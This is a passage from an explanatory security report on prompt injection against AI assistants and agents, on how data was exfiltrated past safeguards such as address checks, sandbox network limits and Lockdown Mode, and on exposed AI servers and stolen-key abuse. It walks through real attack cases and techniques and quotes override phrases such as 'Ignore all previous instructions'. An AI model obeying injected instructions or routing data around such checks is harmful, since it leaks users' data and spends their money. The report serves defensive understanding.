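Microsoft had the same problem again a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that began when the victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link. The link contained the attacker's instruction as a search term, and the instruction made Copilot put the title of one of the victim's emails into an image address. Microsoft's software turned such images into harmless text only after Copilot had finished writing, and the browser loaded the image before then.

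The page loaded the image from Bing, as its policy allowed, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address. According to The Next Web, filters that check links for phishing were unlikely to have caught the attack because the link led to Microsoft's own site. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

Blocking images doesn't affect requests that tools make, so an operator might also limit which sites the tools can contact. Lan and colleagues found that a list of allowed sites stopped all 30 attempts in their test, while 20 of 30 succeeded against an instruction to ignore commands in web pages. The list's result was almost guaranteed because the attacker's site clearly wasn't on it. They acknowledge that an attacker could instead use a hacked legitimate site or a trusted site that redirects visitors elsewhere.

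A short list also makes an agent much less useful for research. According to OpenAI, strict lists produce so many false alarms that people may learn to click through the warnings.

OpenAI therefore checks the whole address instead of only the site. Its web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, records public addresses, and ChatGPT can automatically open any address the crawler has recorded. Otherwise, the system has ChatGPT try another site or warns the user before opening the address. The invented museum address would fail this check, because no public page would have linked to that exact combination of school and date. The check also prevents ChatGPT from automatically opening some harmless addresses, since the crawler won't have recorded them all.

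An attacker can get around the check by having the agent spell out the secret with addresses that are already public. Embrace The Red describes using 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. The agent opens the page for the first character, then the page for the second, and so on, and the server's log shows the order. With 1,296 pages, one for every pair of characters, the agent would need half as many requests.

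Radware's *ZombieAgent* used a ready-made list like this to get around a simpler rule, which let ChatGPT open addresses only exactly as provided. Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, so that a repeated letter wouldn't get through. This would slow the attack, but some data could still leak.

### Blocking traffic or asking first

A stricter approach is to cut off outside connections. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, limits browsing to saved copies of web pages, so the request never reaches the live site. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says most users don't need it. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says that search results may be out of date or missing, and that users lose agent mode and deep research, a feature that searches many sources to produce a report.

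A saved page can still contain an injection that distorts the answer. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Data can also leave through connected apps. In workspaces managed by an organisation, administrators decide which apps remain available in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. A company might reasonably trust GitHub, for example, but anyone can read a comment on a public GitHub page.

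Data may also leave through connections that a block on ordinary web traffic misses. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a flaw in the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. The environment restricted direct internet access, but code could still look up domain names. A lookup eventually reaches the server that answers for the domain, and an attacker may control that server. The researchers could therefore send out private data by putting it in the names. OpenAI fixed the flaw on February 20, 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of malicious use.

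eSecurity Planet's *Check Point Research Reveals ChatGPT Data Exfiltration Flaw* notes that this leak also avoided a requirement for users to approve data sharing through outside services. Such a requirement doesn't protect connections that never trigger the approval step.

Asking the user about every connection would remove much of an agent's benefit, and Lan and colleagues also doubt that users could judge a request described as a connectivity check. OpenAI tries to ask less often. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says ChatGPT's safeguards look for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party, then either block the transfer or show the user the information and ask for confirmation.

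Showing the user the information to be sent is important because a trusted destination can be misleading. In EchoLeak, a confirmation message that named only the destination would have shown the employee a connection to Microsoft Teams. Even when users can see the data, they may believe the attacker's reason for sending it. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack in which an email requested an employee's name and address, supposedly for a compliance check, and said the assistant was fully authorised to process employee profiles. The attack worked in half of the tests. A user who found the email convincing might well have approved the transfer.

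## Are these attacks happening outside research?

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, usually to show that a product had a flaw. It's harder to tell how much anyone else uses prompt injection, partly because some reports treat a hidden instruction on a web page as if it had already robbed somebody. The evidence falls into four grades:

- **Demonstration:** a researcher makes the attack work in a test.
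- **Payload found in public:** somebody has put an injection where a stranger's AI system might read it.
- **Attempt against a real system:** somebody aims an injection at a product or service in actual use.
- **Confirmed loss:** the injection works and costs the victim money, data or something else of value.

Tenable's attacks on Gemini and the EchoLeak attack on Copilot were demonstrations. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes another, a laboratory test that used hidden text to take over an unprotected email summariser. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, acknowledges similar work by the researcher behind Embrace The Red. In that case, the assistant had to open a malicious file during a chat session, using commands it could run without asking the user. Tenet's agentjacking is harder to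 classify because it may have reached companies that hadn't agreed to a test, but the attackers were researchers using their own package.

### Instructions on public web pages

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which describes a search for prompt injections on the public web. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, mostly static ones such as blogs and forums. The archive skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. This kind of search also misses private email and server logs.

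Google first looked for familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, because research papers and security blogs quote injections in order to explain them. Gemini then judged whether the suspicious text belonged to the page's subject or seemed out of place, and people checked the results. Most of the injections fell into these categories:

- pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone
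- guidance from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include extra context
- attempts to make assistants promote a business
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including a link to a page that never finishes loading
- attempts to steal data
- attempts to delete files on the user's machine

Google labels only the theft and deletion attempts malicious, and found them crude. One theft attempt was clearly a site owner's experiment, and the deletion command Google examined seemed unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Its post doesn't report that any of the payloads it found in public harmed anyone.

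### A 32 percent rise from an unknown number

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32 percent more cases in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It doesn't give the starting number, so the rise could be from 2,500 cases to 3,300, or from 25 to 33, which one person could cause by adding a few pages. It also doesn't say whether it counted pages or whole sites, or whether it adjusted for the different sizes of the snapshots.

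In a separate study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 were real injections. These injections were on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000, on only 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website).

The researchers added injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. The table shows their apparent purposes, and some injections had more than one.

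| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improving a reputation or promoting something | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Most injections in the disruption category are demands for nonsense, such as an endless series of random numbers. The category also includes 157 injections meant to make the system run a command, such as one that deletes a database. These 157 injections and the 13 theft attempts are the closest match to Google's malicious category, and they appear on about 150 pages. If Google's starting number was similar, a 32 percent rise would mean about 50 more pages. This is a rough guess because the two teams used different data and definitions.

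Site operators wrote about 81 percent of the Common Crawl injections. Only 1.8 percent came from comments and other user contributions, the closest parallel to a stranger writing in someone else's log. Counting individual injections can also overstate how widespread they are, because one template with instructions for the assistant to send its user to another site appeared 1,262 times on a single host.

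Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, giving each model the pages in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was highest, at 8 percent, for small models given plain text. Another 654 runs ended in errors, often because the page was too long for the model, so the low overall rate partly reflects errors rather than resistance. The test covered only summaries, and an agent with tools might behave differently.

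These results fit the laboratory findings on logs, where explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions rarely worked. Nearly all the injections Khodayari and colleagues found were orders of this kind. But they and Google had both searched for such phrases, which don't appear in the false diagnoses that misled AIOps agents. A phrase search is therefore best at finding the payloads that current models resist most reliably. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, and the scans can't rule out subtler attacks.

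### Payments and deleted files

The security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections on live websites. One, hidden in a page's code, gives an agent a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps for completing the payment. Another uses the page's metadata to direct agents to a donation link. A third, in text that any visitor can see, contains a command to delete files.

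Sewani takes the precise payment instructions as proof that whoever wrote them meant them for immediate use. They show what the writer wanted an agent to do, but a joke could be just as precise. Several of the ten payloads look more like pranks by site owners than crimes. One is an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another is to repeat the word "cows" throughout the summary. A payload listed as an attempt to steal a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition, so the page may have been a puzzle.

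Even a payload written as a joke could cause an agent with access to a payment account to lose real money. Sewani's ten cases are all payloads found in public. He concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he names no victim and no agent that carried out any of the instructions.

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Google's post supports this by attributing most of the injections to individual site authors. Forcepoint's post contains no such statement, and Sewani argues that the same templates on several sites "suggest organized tooling". That inference seems weak, because people can copy a famous phrase like "Ignore all previous instructions" without knowing each other. In Khodayari and colleagues' study, 54 templates accounted for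 95 percent of the injections, yet the researchers saw no evidence of coordination.

### Tools for sale

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection. It draws on research that the email security company Proofpoint published in July. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for software that generates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

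The email generator writes the instruction in white text on a white background. The calendar tool puts it in a meeting agenda, along with a request to delete the instruction afterwards. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar without the victim accepting it, so an assistant could read it when summarising the week. One of the PDFs contains an instruction to send out all the user's spreadsheets, but the instruction is in a part of the file that an agent may never process as text.

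Proofpoint calls the techniques "still experimental" and says most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well. The advertisements show that somebody expects a market, but not that any customer has used the tools successfully. This evidence therefore belongs with the payloads, though only loosely, because Proofpoint saw the advertisements on forums and not in an attack.

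### Attempts against real systems

Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported a stronger case in March 2026, among injections it had detected on malicious websites. One injection, on a scam page, was meant to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve the page. Such systems exist, and the scammers would clearly have profited if the attack had worked. Proofpoint cites the case as an example of criminal use but doesn't say that the reviewer was fooled. The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons also targeted real assistants, though for marketing.

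Another attempt targeted people who study malware. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that steals browser data and stored passwords from Macs and lets its operator run commands on them. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, noticed the program in June 2026 and has high confidence that it is part of a known set of North Korea-aligned activity.

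The program contains 38 fake system messages meant for an AI tool that analysts might use to examine the file. They do nothing to the infected computer. Some are false reports that the tool has run out of memory or disk space, and others are warnings that the file contains an injection. Markers around the messages imitate those that such a tool might use to separate its instructions from the file. If the model treats the messages as reports about its own session, it may stop early or refuse to continue, and the analyst may miss what the program does.

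Gaslight's method resembles the forged log structure that misled GPT-4o mini. SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and doesn't report that the messages misled any AI tool. Gaslight counts as an attempt because its makers aimed the text at tools that analysts use, though perhaps not at a specific one. Check Point had already described a simpler Windows example in 2025, which SentinelLABS calls a proof of concept.

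### The destructive prompt in Amazon Q

In July 2025, a hacker added a prompt to Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon sent the prompt out to users in version 1.84.0 of the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to an access token in Amazon's build system that had broader permissions than it needed. The hacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included that code. According to CyberInsider, the first change dates from July 13, and automated tests missed the script that fetched the prompt because it ran only in production.

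This attack on a real system failed because a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, and AWS says the code changed no customer's systems. Amazon revoked the token, withdrew the release and replaced it with version 1.85.0. The hacker told 404 Media (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*) that they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater" and could have done much more damage with the same access.

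The hacker changed the assistant's own software instead of poisoning a log, so the prompt would have arrived as part of a product that users trusted. Treating logs or web pages as untrusted data wouldn't have helped, but tighter permissions and a review of each change could have stopped the attack. Once Amazon had found the code, it could remove it with an update, whereas updating an assistant doesn't remove text that strangers have already written in its logs.

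### A wallet emptied by a public post

At least one prompt injection has led to a confirmed loss. On May 4, 2026, an attacker used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to take cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to it. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records the transfer of three billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000.

The attack involved a second agent, Bankrbot, which could move money from the wallet. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker first gave the wallet a digital membership token, which expanded what Bankrbot would let it transfer, and then posted a message to Grok in Morse code on X. Grok reportedly translated it into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot treated the reply as an order to pay.

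Grok may have only translated a message. The fault was that another program treated its output as authorization to spend money, much as a coding agent accepted the false repair that Sentry's own agent had repeated. Some details are uncertain because the attacker's post was deleted before CryptoSlate could examine it. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*, a summary on a news aggregator, says the attacker returned 80 percent of the money after being identified.

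### No confirmed loss through a log or search history

The Grok attacker used a public post. The incident reports and studies described here include demonstrations of attacks through poisoned logs and planted search histories, but no confirmed losses from either.

This absence is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare. Logs are private, so nobody can scan them the way Google scanned the web. A company that suffered an attack might also mistake it for something else. If a coding agent installed a malicious package after reading a forged error report, investigators would find the package and a command run with the developer's permissions. Without a record of what the agent had read, they might well blame the developer.

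## How do AI services become exposed to the internet, and how many are?

Exposed AI services are easier to count than poisoned logs because a service that strangers can use will usually respond when a researcher's computer contacts it. But within 14 months, published counts of servers running Ollama, a popular program, rose from 1,139 to about 300,000 and then fell to 7,675, mostly because researchers counted them differently.

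Changing one setting can be enough to make an AI service public. One example is Ollama, free software for running language models on one's own computer.

### One setting in Ollama

Once started, Ollama listens, meaning it waits for requests from other programs, such as a chat window or a coding assistant. It listens at an address, which determines which of the computer's network connections it accepts requests from, and a port, which is a number that distinguishes it from other programs on the same machine.

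By default, Ollama listens on port 11434 at 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself, so only programs on the same machine can connect. centron's *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026) explains that a second computer in the same office can't connect, however its user configures it.

Suppose the museum's engineer installs Ollama on an office computer and wants colleagues to use it too. At first only that computer can connect, so it's reasonable that Ollama doesn't ask for a password. The engineer then changes the listening address to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama accept connections through every network the computer is on. Colleagues can now use the model, but so can anyone else who can reach the port.

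The office computer probably isn't open to the whole internet yet, because its router normally blocks incoming connections unless somebody sets it to forward the port. blackMORE Ops warns against forwarding the port. A rented cloud server often has its own public address, so the one setting may be enough to expose it unless a firewall blocks the port.

Ollama can also become public while keeping its default address. Its documentation shows how to connect it to a proxy or a tunnel, which accepts requests from elsewhere and passes them to Ollama as if they came from its own machine. The sample configurations don't include a login, so an engineer who copies them without adding one may expose the model to the internet.

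Some owners may have exposed Ollama without changing its default setting. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a security company's warning about a since-fixed flaw in Ollama, says the program listens on all network connections by default. Ollama's documentation contradicts this, but both could be right about different installations. A forum post, tianpan.co's *175,000 Ollama Servers Are Exposed to the Public Internet*, says Ollama listens on all connections (0.0.0.0) by default in Docker, a system for running programs in isolated packages.

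*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026), an independent researcher's study, puts much of the blame for the exposure on hosting companies. They promote rented servers for AI with tutorials and one-click installations, but mostly leave out security advice. This may help explain why so many exposed servers are at hosting companies, although people also rent servers there for many other purposes.

### Chat interfaces and workflow builders

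Many people use a model through a separate program with its own web page. Open WebUI provides a chat window, while Flowise and Langflow let people build AI workflows from ready-made parts, such as a model, a document search and an email account. If the page is public and has no login, a visitor can use whatever the owner has connected.

In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr measured how often AI services are exposed to the internet. Marr works for Intruder, a company that sells scans for exposed systems, and The Hacker News (2026) published an account of the study in May. He searched the public records of website security certificates for names that begin with words like "ai" or "llm", which gave him about a million services to scan.

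| Program | Reachable from the internet | Usable without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | over 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow | over 300 | 25 | about 8% |
| Flowise | over 2,650 | 92 | about 3% |
| Open WebUI | over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

Nearly all of the Open WebUI pages could be reached but were not open to use. A count of public Open WebUI addresses would therefore be a very poor estimate of how many servers strangers could get into. The shares may also differ elsewhere, because a server with a recognisable domain name probably has a more careful owner than a forgotten test machine.

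Open Flowise installations were rare, but one serious case involved a business that supplied chatbots to other companies. Its installation showed visitors the workflows and the personality written for each customer's chatbot, and listed the credentials stored on the server. Flowise hid the credentials' values, but Marr points out that a visitor might still have used them through the tools connected to the chatbot.

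Some of the software makes this mistake easy. Marr found that many projects leave authentication off in a new installation and log the first visitor straight into an account with full control, so the service is exposed until the owner adds a password.

Exposed chatbots can also leak what people type into them. *Security Flaw in AI Chatbots Exposes Explicit User Fantasies* (Kost, 2025) describes misconfigured sexual role-play chatbots that published users' prompts almost in real time. The security company UpGuard collected the exposed text for 24 hours.

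### Agents, keys and databases

MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools, can have the same fault. In May 2026, the scanning company Censys found 12,520 MCP servers that required no credentials, at 8,758 network addresses, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). The danger depends on what each server's tools can do. A stranger gains little from looking up train times but could learn a great deal by searching a company's files.

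Most organisations seem to keep their MCP servers private. The cloud security company Wiz found MCP servers in at least 80 percent of cloud environments, but only 5 percent of environments had one exposed to the internet (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Agents can spread much faster than people learn to secure them. OpenClaw, an agent people talk to through messaging apps, added a web control panel on January 5, 2026. Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Censys saw two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by April 7. It's unclear how many would have let a stranger in.

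An operator can also give away access by publishing an API key, a secret code that lets anyone who has it use a model on the operator's account. Marr found several role-play chatbots that ran on Anthropic's Claude and displayed their keys in plain text. A stranger with a model provider's key can spend the owner's money, whereas Sentry's public keys only let a stranger submit error reports. Attackers also steal keys from the platforms that store them, so keeping a key off public pages isn't always enough. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports security incidents at at least 14 such platforms in October and early November.

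Gateways such as LiteLLM pass requests to several model providers and hold the keys for all of them in one place. Censys (2026) found that the number of LiteLLM installations on the public internet nearly doubled in nine months.

A chatbot's login doesn't protect the database behind it if that database has its own public address. Many AI products use a vector database, which stores text as lists of numbers so that software can find passages with a similar meaning. The OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) records that the company Legit Security found hundreds of open model servers and vector databases leaking emails, financial records and API keys. The owners had secured most of the servers by the time of the OECD's entry.

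Even the tools that monitor AI hardware can be exposed to the internet. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, more than 2,000 servers at about 300 organisations let anyone read telemetry from their AI chips, including how heavily the owners were using them. Nvidia has fixed a flaw that let strangers crash the monitoring tool, but each operator still decides who can reach it.

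### From 1,139 servers to 300,000

Cisco's count of Ollama servers, made with the search engine Shodan, is the lowest. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, both used Censys' scans. The newest count is from the security company Rapid7, as reported in Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026).

| Source | Published | What it counted | Ollama servers |
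|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Results of a Shodan search | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Servers seen in a one-day snapshot | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | January 2026 | Every server seen during 293 days | 175,108 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Results of a Shodan search | over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | No method given | about 300,000 |
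| Rapid7 | November 2026 | Open servers in a scan on November 10 | 7,675 |

Censys found more than 18 times as many servers as Cisco. The most likely reason is that Cisco could find only servers that Shodan had already visited and recognised as Ollama, a limit Cisco acknowledges. Cisco also searched for Ollama on its standard port, while Censys scans every port and found over a quarter of its servers on others. Missing a quarter of the servers would still leave most of the gap, though. Growth can't explain much of it either, because the two published in the same month.

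Some of the servers in Censys's larger figure were probably honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to imitate vulnerable machines and record attacks. More than half of the Ollama servers were in one Amazon network, where over 70 percent of the machines appeared to run at least 49 services each. At Hetzner, a German hosting company, no machine ran more than 26. Censys therefore removed every machine with more than 45 services, which halved the total. This rule is rough, since it would keep a simple decoy and remove a real machine that ran that many services.

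The count of 175,108 servers is large mainly because it is cumulative. SentinelLABS and Censys included every server they saw over 293 days, even if it was online for only an afternoon. They saw 36 percent of the servers only once. A stable core of about 23,000 servers produced most of the 7.23 million observations. Those observations average about 25,000 a day, so if the scans recorded each server roughly once a day, about 25,000 were online at a time, which is close to the 21,100 in Censys's one-day snapshot.

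Changing addresses may inflate the cumulative figure further. Many internet providers give home customers a new address from time to time, and it is hard to tell from a scan that the same computer is behind it. A home computer that changed address every month could be counted as about ten servers over the 293 days. By one classification, 56 percent of the servers were on networks of the kind that serve homes and offices. SentinelLABS doesn't mention correcting for changed addresses or removing decoys.

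*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated Cisco's Shodan search in April 2026 and found 22 times as many servers. Its author admits that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama, but argues that this can't explain the whole rise. It might explain nearly all of it, because Censys had already found 21,100 servers in the month Cisco published, so Shodan may have been missing servers that were already online.

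Cyera's estimate of 300,000 for Ollama is the hardest to accept as a count at a single point in time. In July 2026, Censys found 267,915 addresses for 44 AI products, of which 113,926 were for n8n, a workflow automation program. That leaves about 154,000 for Ollama and everything else. Cyera may have counted cumulatively, but it doesn't describe its method, so nobody can check.

Ollama exposure doesn't seem to have swung nearly as much as these counts do. Taken in order, they multiply by more than 150 in four months, fall by six sevenths, grow twelvefold and then almost vanish. Apart from Cisco's early search, the counts for a single point in time range from about 8,000 to 25,000 servers, depending on how strictly the researchers excluded decoys and closed services. Rapid7's count is near the bottom of that range, but it covers only open servers, so it isn't good evidence of a decline either.

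Measuring growth requires the same method at both dates. Censys used the same method for its 44 products and found a rise of 63 percent between October 2025 and July 2026. An earlier version of its figures, covering 43 products, put the July total at about 294,000, almost a tenth higher than the later version. The growth rate was nearly the same in both versions, so it is more trustworthy than the total.

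Even this rise may reflect little growth in Ollama. If the OpenClaw panels that Censys saw in April were still online in July and were counted in the total, that one new product would account for about four fifths of the increase.

### Reachable and usable

A server that responds to a scan won't necessarily answer a stranger's prompts. Three of the studies tested this by sending harmless prompts. Cisco got a correct answer from 214 of the 1,139 servers it found, or 19 percent. Censys asked each of the 10,600 servers it found about its purpose and its prompt, and about 1,500, or 14 percent, answered at least one question. Marr sent the word "Hello" and got an answer from 31 percent.

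Marr's and Cisco's results don't show that the problem is getting worse, although Marr takes the difference between them as a sign that it is. He sent his greeting only to servers that listed a model, while Cisco's total included servers that it says had no model running. Excluding those servers would have raised Cisco's share far above Marr's.

A server that doesn't answer a test prompt may still be open, because it could be slow or have no model yet. Ollama lets anyone who can connect download a model to the server, so a stranger could add one and then use it. The prompt tests therefore give a minimum count of open servers. Marr also found 518 models on Ollama servers that passed requests to well-known commercial services, potentially at the server owner's expense.

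*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that between 8 and 12 percent of 254 sampled servers in the EU had a model loaded in memory at the time of the check. By default, Ollama unloads a model after five minutes without use, so this is roughly the share of servers that somebody had just been using. The others could still load a model as soon as a request arrived.

Counting missing logins can also overstate exposure. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2 percent of which had an HTTP authentication gate. This gate is a login that the web server demands before it sends any page. Many programs instead send a page that asks for a password. If Mysterium's test missed those passwords, some of the other 98 percent were closed to strangers, as nearly all of Marr's Open WebUI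 pages were.

Rapid7 found more direct evidence that strangers can use these servers by examining the lists of installed models. It saw signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (55 percent), such as model names that the owner is unlikely to have chosen. The true share could be higher, because an outsider who only used an existing model would leave no new entry.

These counts don't show how much harm an open server could do. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* points out that a scan can't distinguish a student's experiment from a company's system for processing customer data. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the type of network for 16 to 19 percent of the servers it studied, depending on the method.

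### What 48 percent with tool calling means

SentinelLABS also reports that over 48 percent of the servers advertised tool calling, which it says lets them run code and contact other systems. If all of these servers could do so, strangers could have made about 84,000 computers carry out such actions.

The figure doesn't prove this, because Ollama's label means only that a model can produce tool calls, which a separate application has to carry out. When a stranger contacts Ollama directly, the stranger's own program supplies the list of tools, receives the tool calls and controls whether they run, so any action would happen on the stranger's computer. Many popular models can produce tool calls whether or not the server's owner has ever connected a tool.

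Nearly half of the servers offered a model that could run an outsider's agent at the owner's expense. Some owners had probably also built their own agents around these models, but a scan of Ollama servers can't show how many did, or whether a stranger could reach the software that runs those agents' tools.

Workflow builders carry out tool calls themselves, so an open one is more dangerous. Marr found that one of the open Flowise installations had tools for writing files and running code on the server. He didn't try them, but thought a visitor could probably have run programs there.

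## What do attackers do with an exposed AI service, and what stops them?

A stranger who finds an exposed AI service can usually run its model for free. They may also be able to read other people's prompts, operate tools or take over the machine, depending on the software and what the owner has connected to it. Much of the evidence comes from honeypots, which record what attackers try but hold nothing worth stealing, so it shows what attackers want more clearly than what victims have lost.

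### Finding, testing and selling access

The security company GreyNoise ran decoys that imitated Ollama servers. Its *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days, so most of the total came from one operation.

That operation sent trivial messages to at least 73 model endpoints, most often "hi" or a question about how many states the United States has. GreyNoise thinks the aim was to find misconfigured proxies that would pass a stranger's request to a paid service such as OpenAI's. An answer would show that the proxy worked, and the messages were too ordinary to set off an alarm. GreyNoise attributes the operation to professional attackers because both addresses had a long history of exploiting known software flaws.

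Some of the other sessions were probably harmless. In these, someone tried to make the decoys contact an outside server, for example by telling Ollama to download a model from it. GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug bounty hunters were behind most of them.

Attackers may sell access to the exposed services they have tested, according to Cohen and Fogel's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026). Their company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 sessions on its own decoys in December 2025 and January 2026. Bots first searched the internet for open AI services. Two to eight hours later, on average, other machines tested what those services could do. Cohen and Fogel link the testing machines to silver.inc, a website that sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price.

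The evidence for the link is timing and shared infrastructure, and the published overview doesn't follow any single server from discovery to sale. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a group looking for MCP servers, which Pillar considers separate from silver.inc. GreyNoise and Pillar may also have recorded some of the same activity, because one of GreyNoise's two busy addresses belongs to a block of 256 that Pillar ties to silver.inc.

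Resellers also use stolen keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) covers research by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant on services that pool stolen access. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night can profit at that price only because it doesn't pay for the models.

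### A day's bill for a stolen key

A stolen key can be far more expensive for its owner than an open Ollama server, because the provider charges for every token. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig gives 2 billion tokens a day as an example of heavy abuse. Suppose nine tenths of those tokens are input, and the model costs $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output. These prices are assumptions, since each provider sets its own for each model. The bill for one day is then

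1,800 × $5 + 200 × $25 = $14,000

where 1,800 and 200 are the millions of tokens going in and coming out.

Actual bills have been much higher. Google and Mandiant describe charges of more than $100,000 in a day. In one case, a thief supplying Jet Night made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and cost the victim nearly $1 million. That is about $2 a call, which buys about 285,000 tokens at the assumed prices. An ordinary chat question uses far fewer tokens, so the calls may have come from agents that resend a long text at every step, or the thief may have used a more expensive model.

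TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can reach six figures in six minutes. At the average rate in the Jet Night case, six minutes would cost about $12,500. Still, an attacker can send requests very quickly. In a May 2026 case described in Business Standard's *LLMJacking*, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the cloud service's limits slowed the traffic. Many of the requests seemed to come from a reseller's customers.

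A company can receive such a bill even if it doesn't use AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's cloud AI services were off until the intruders used stolen credentials to turn them on.

### Someone else's model as the planner

Attackers also use exposed models to plan attacks on other people. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an automated hacking program that Sysdig observed on June 12, 2026. The program sent its requests to an Ollama server that somebody had left open, so its operator didn't need a stolen key or a software flaw to use the model.

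The program gave the model one narrow job at a time, such as identifying a target's software, matching it to known flaws, writing a test exploit or picking passwords out of a stolen file. Another stage directed the whole sequence, aiming to run commands on the target. In one version, the model could only propose attacks, and ordinary code checked whether they had worked.

Sysdig could read all of this because the program sent its full instructions with every request. During the first session, which lasted about eight and a half hours, the developer kept adding and rewriting stages. Several instructions told the model to treat anything captured from a target as data and never follow commands in it, evidently because the developer was worried about prompt injection from the systems under attack.

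All the targets were on private networks. They included made-up practice applications and an address range used by HackTheBox, a training service for security testers. Clark accepts that the program might have a legitimate purpose, although using the server without permission would still be illegal. The case shows that someone can use a stranger's server to develop an attack tool, but Sysdig saw no break-in at a real organisation.

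Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a later case that looks more clearly criminal. The operators of another agent sent its instructions to a decoy run by the security company Symantec. The agent was to search the internet for targets, steal databases and credentials, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The decoy had no real model behind it, so the case doesn't show how well the agent worked.

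In both cases, the attacker's own software ran the tools. Clark points out that the server's owner would see a busy machine and an open port but no sign of the larger attack. The attacker also has no account that a commercial provider could ban.

### What Bleeding Llama leaked

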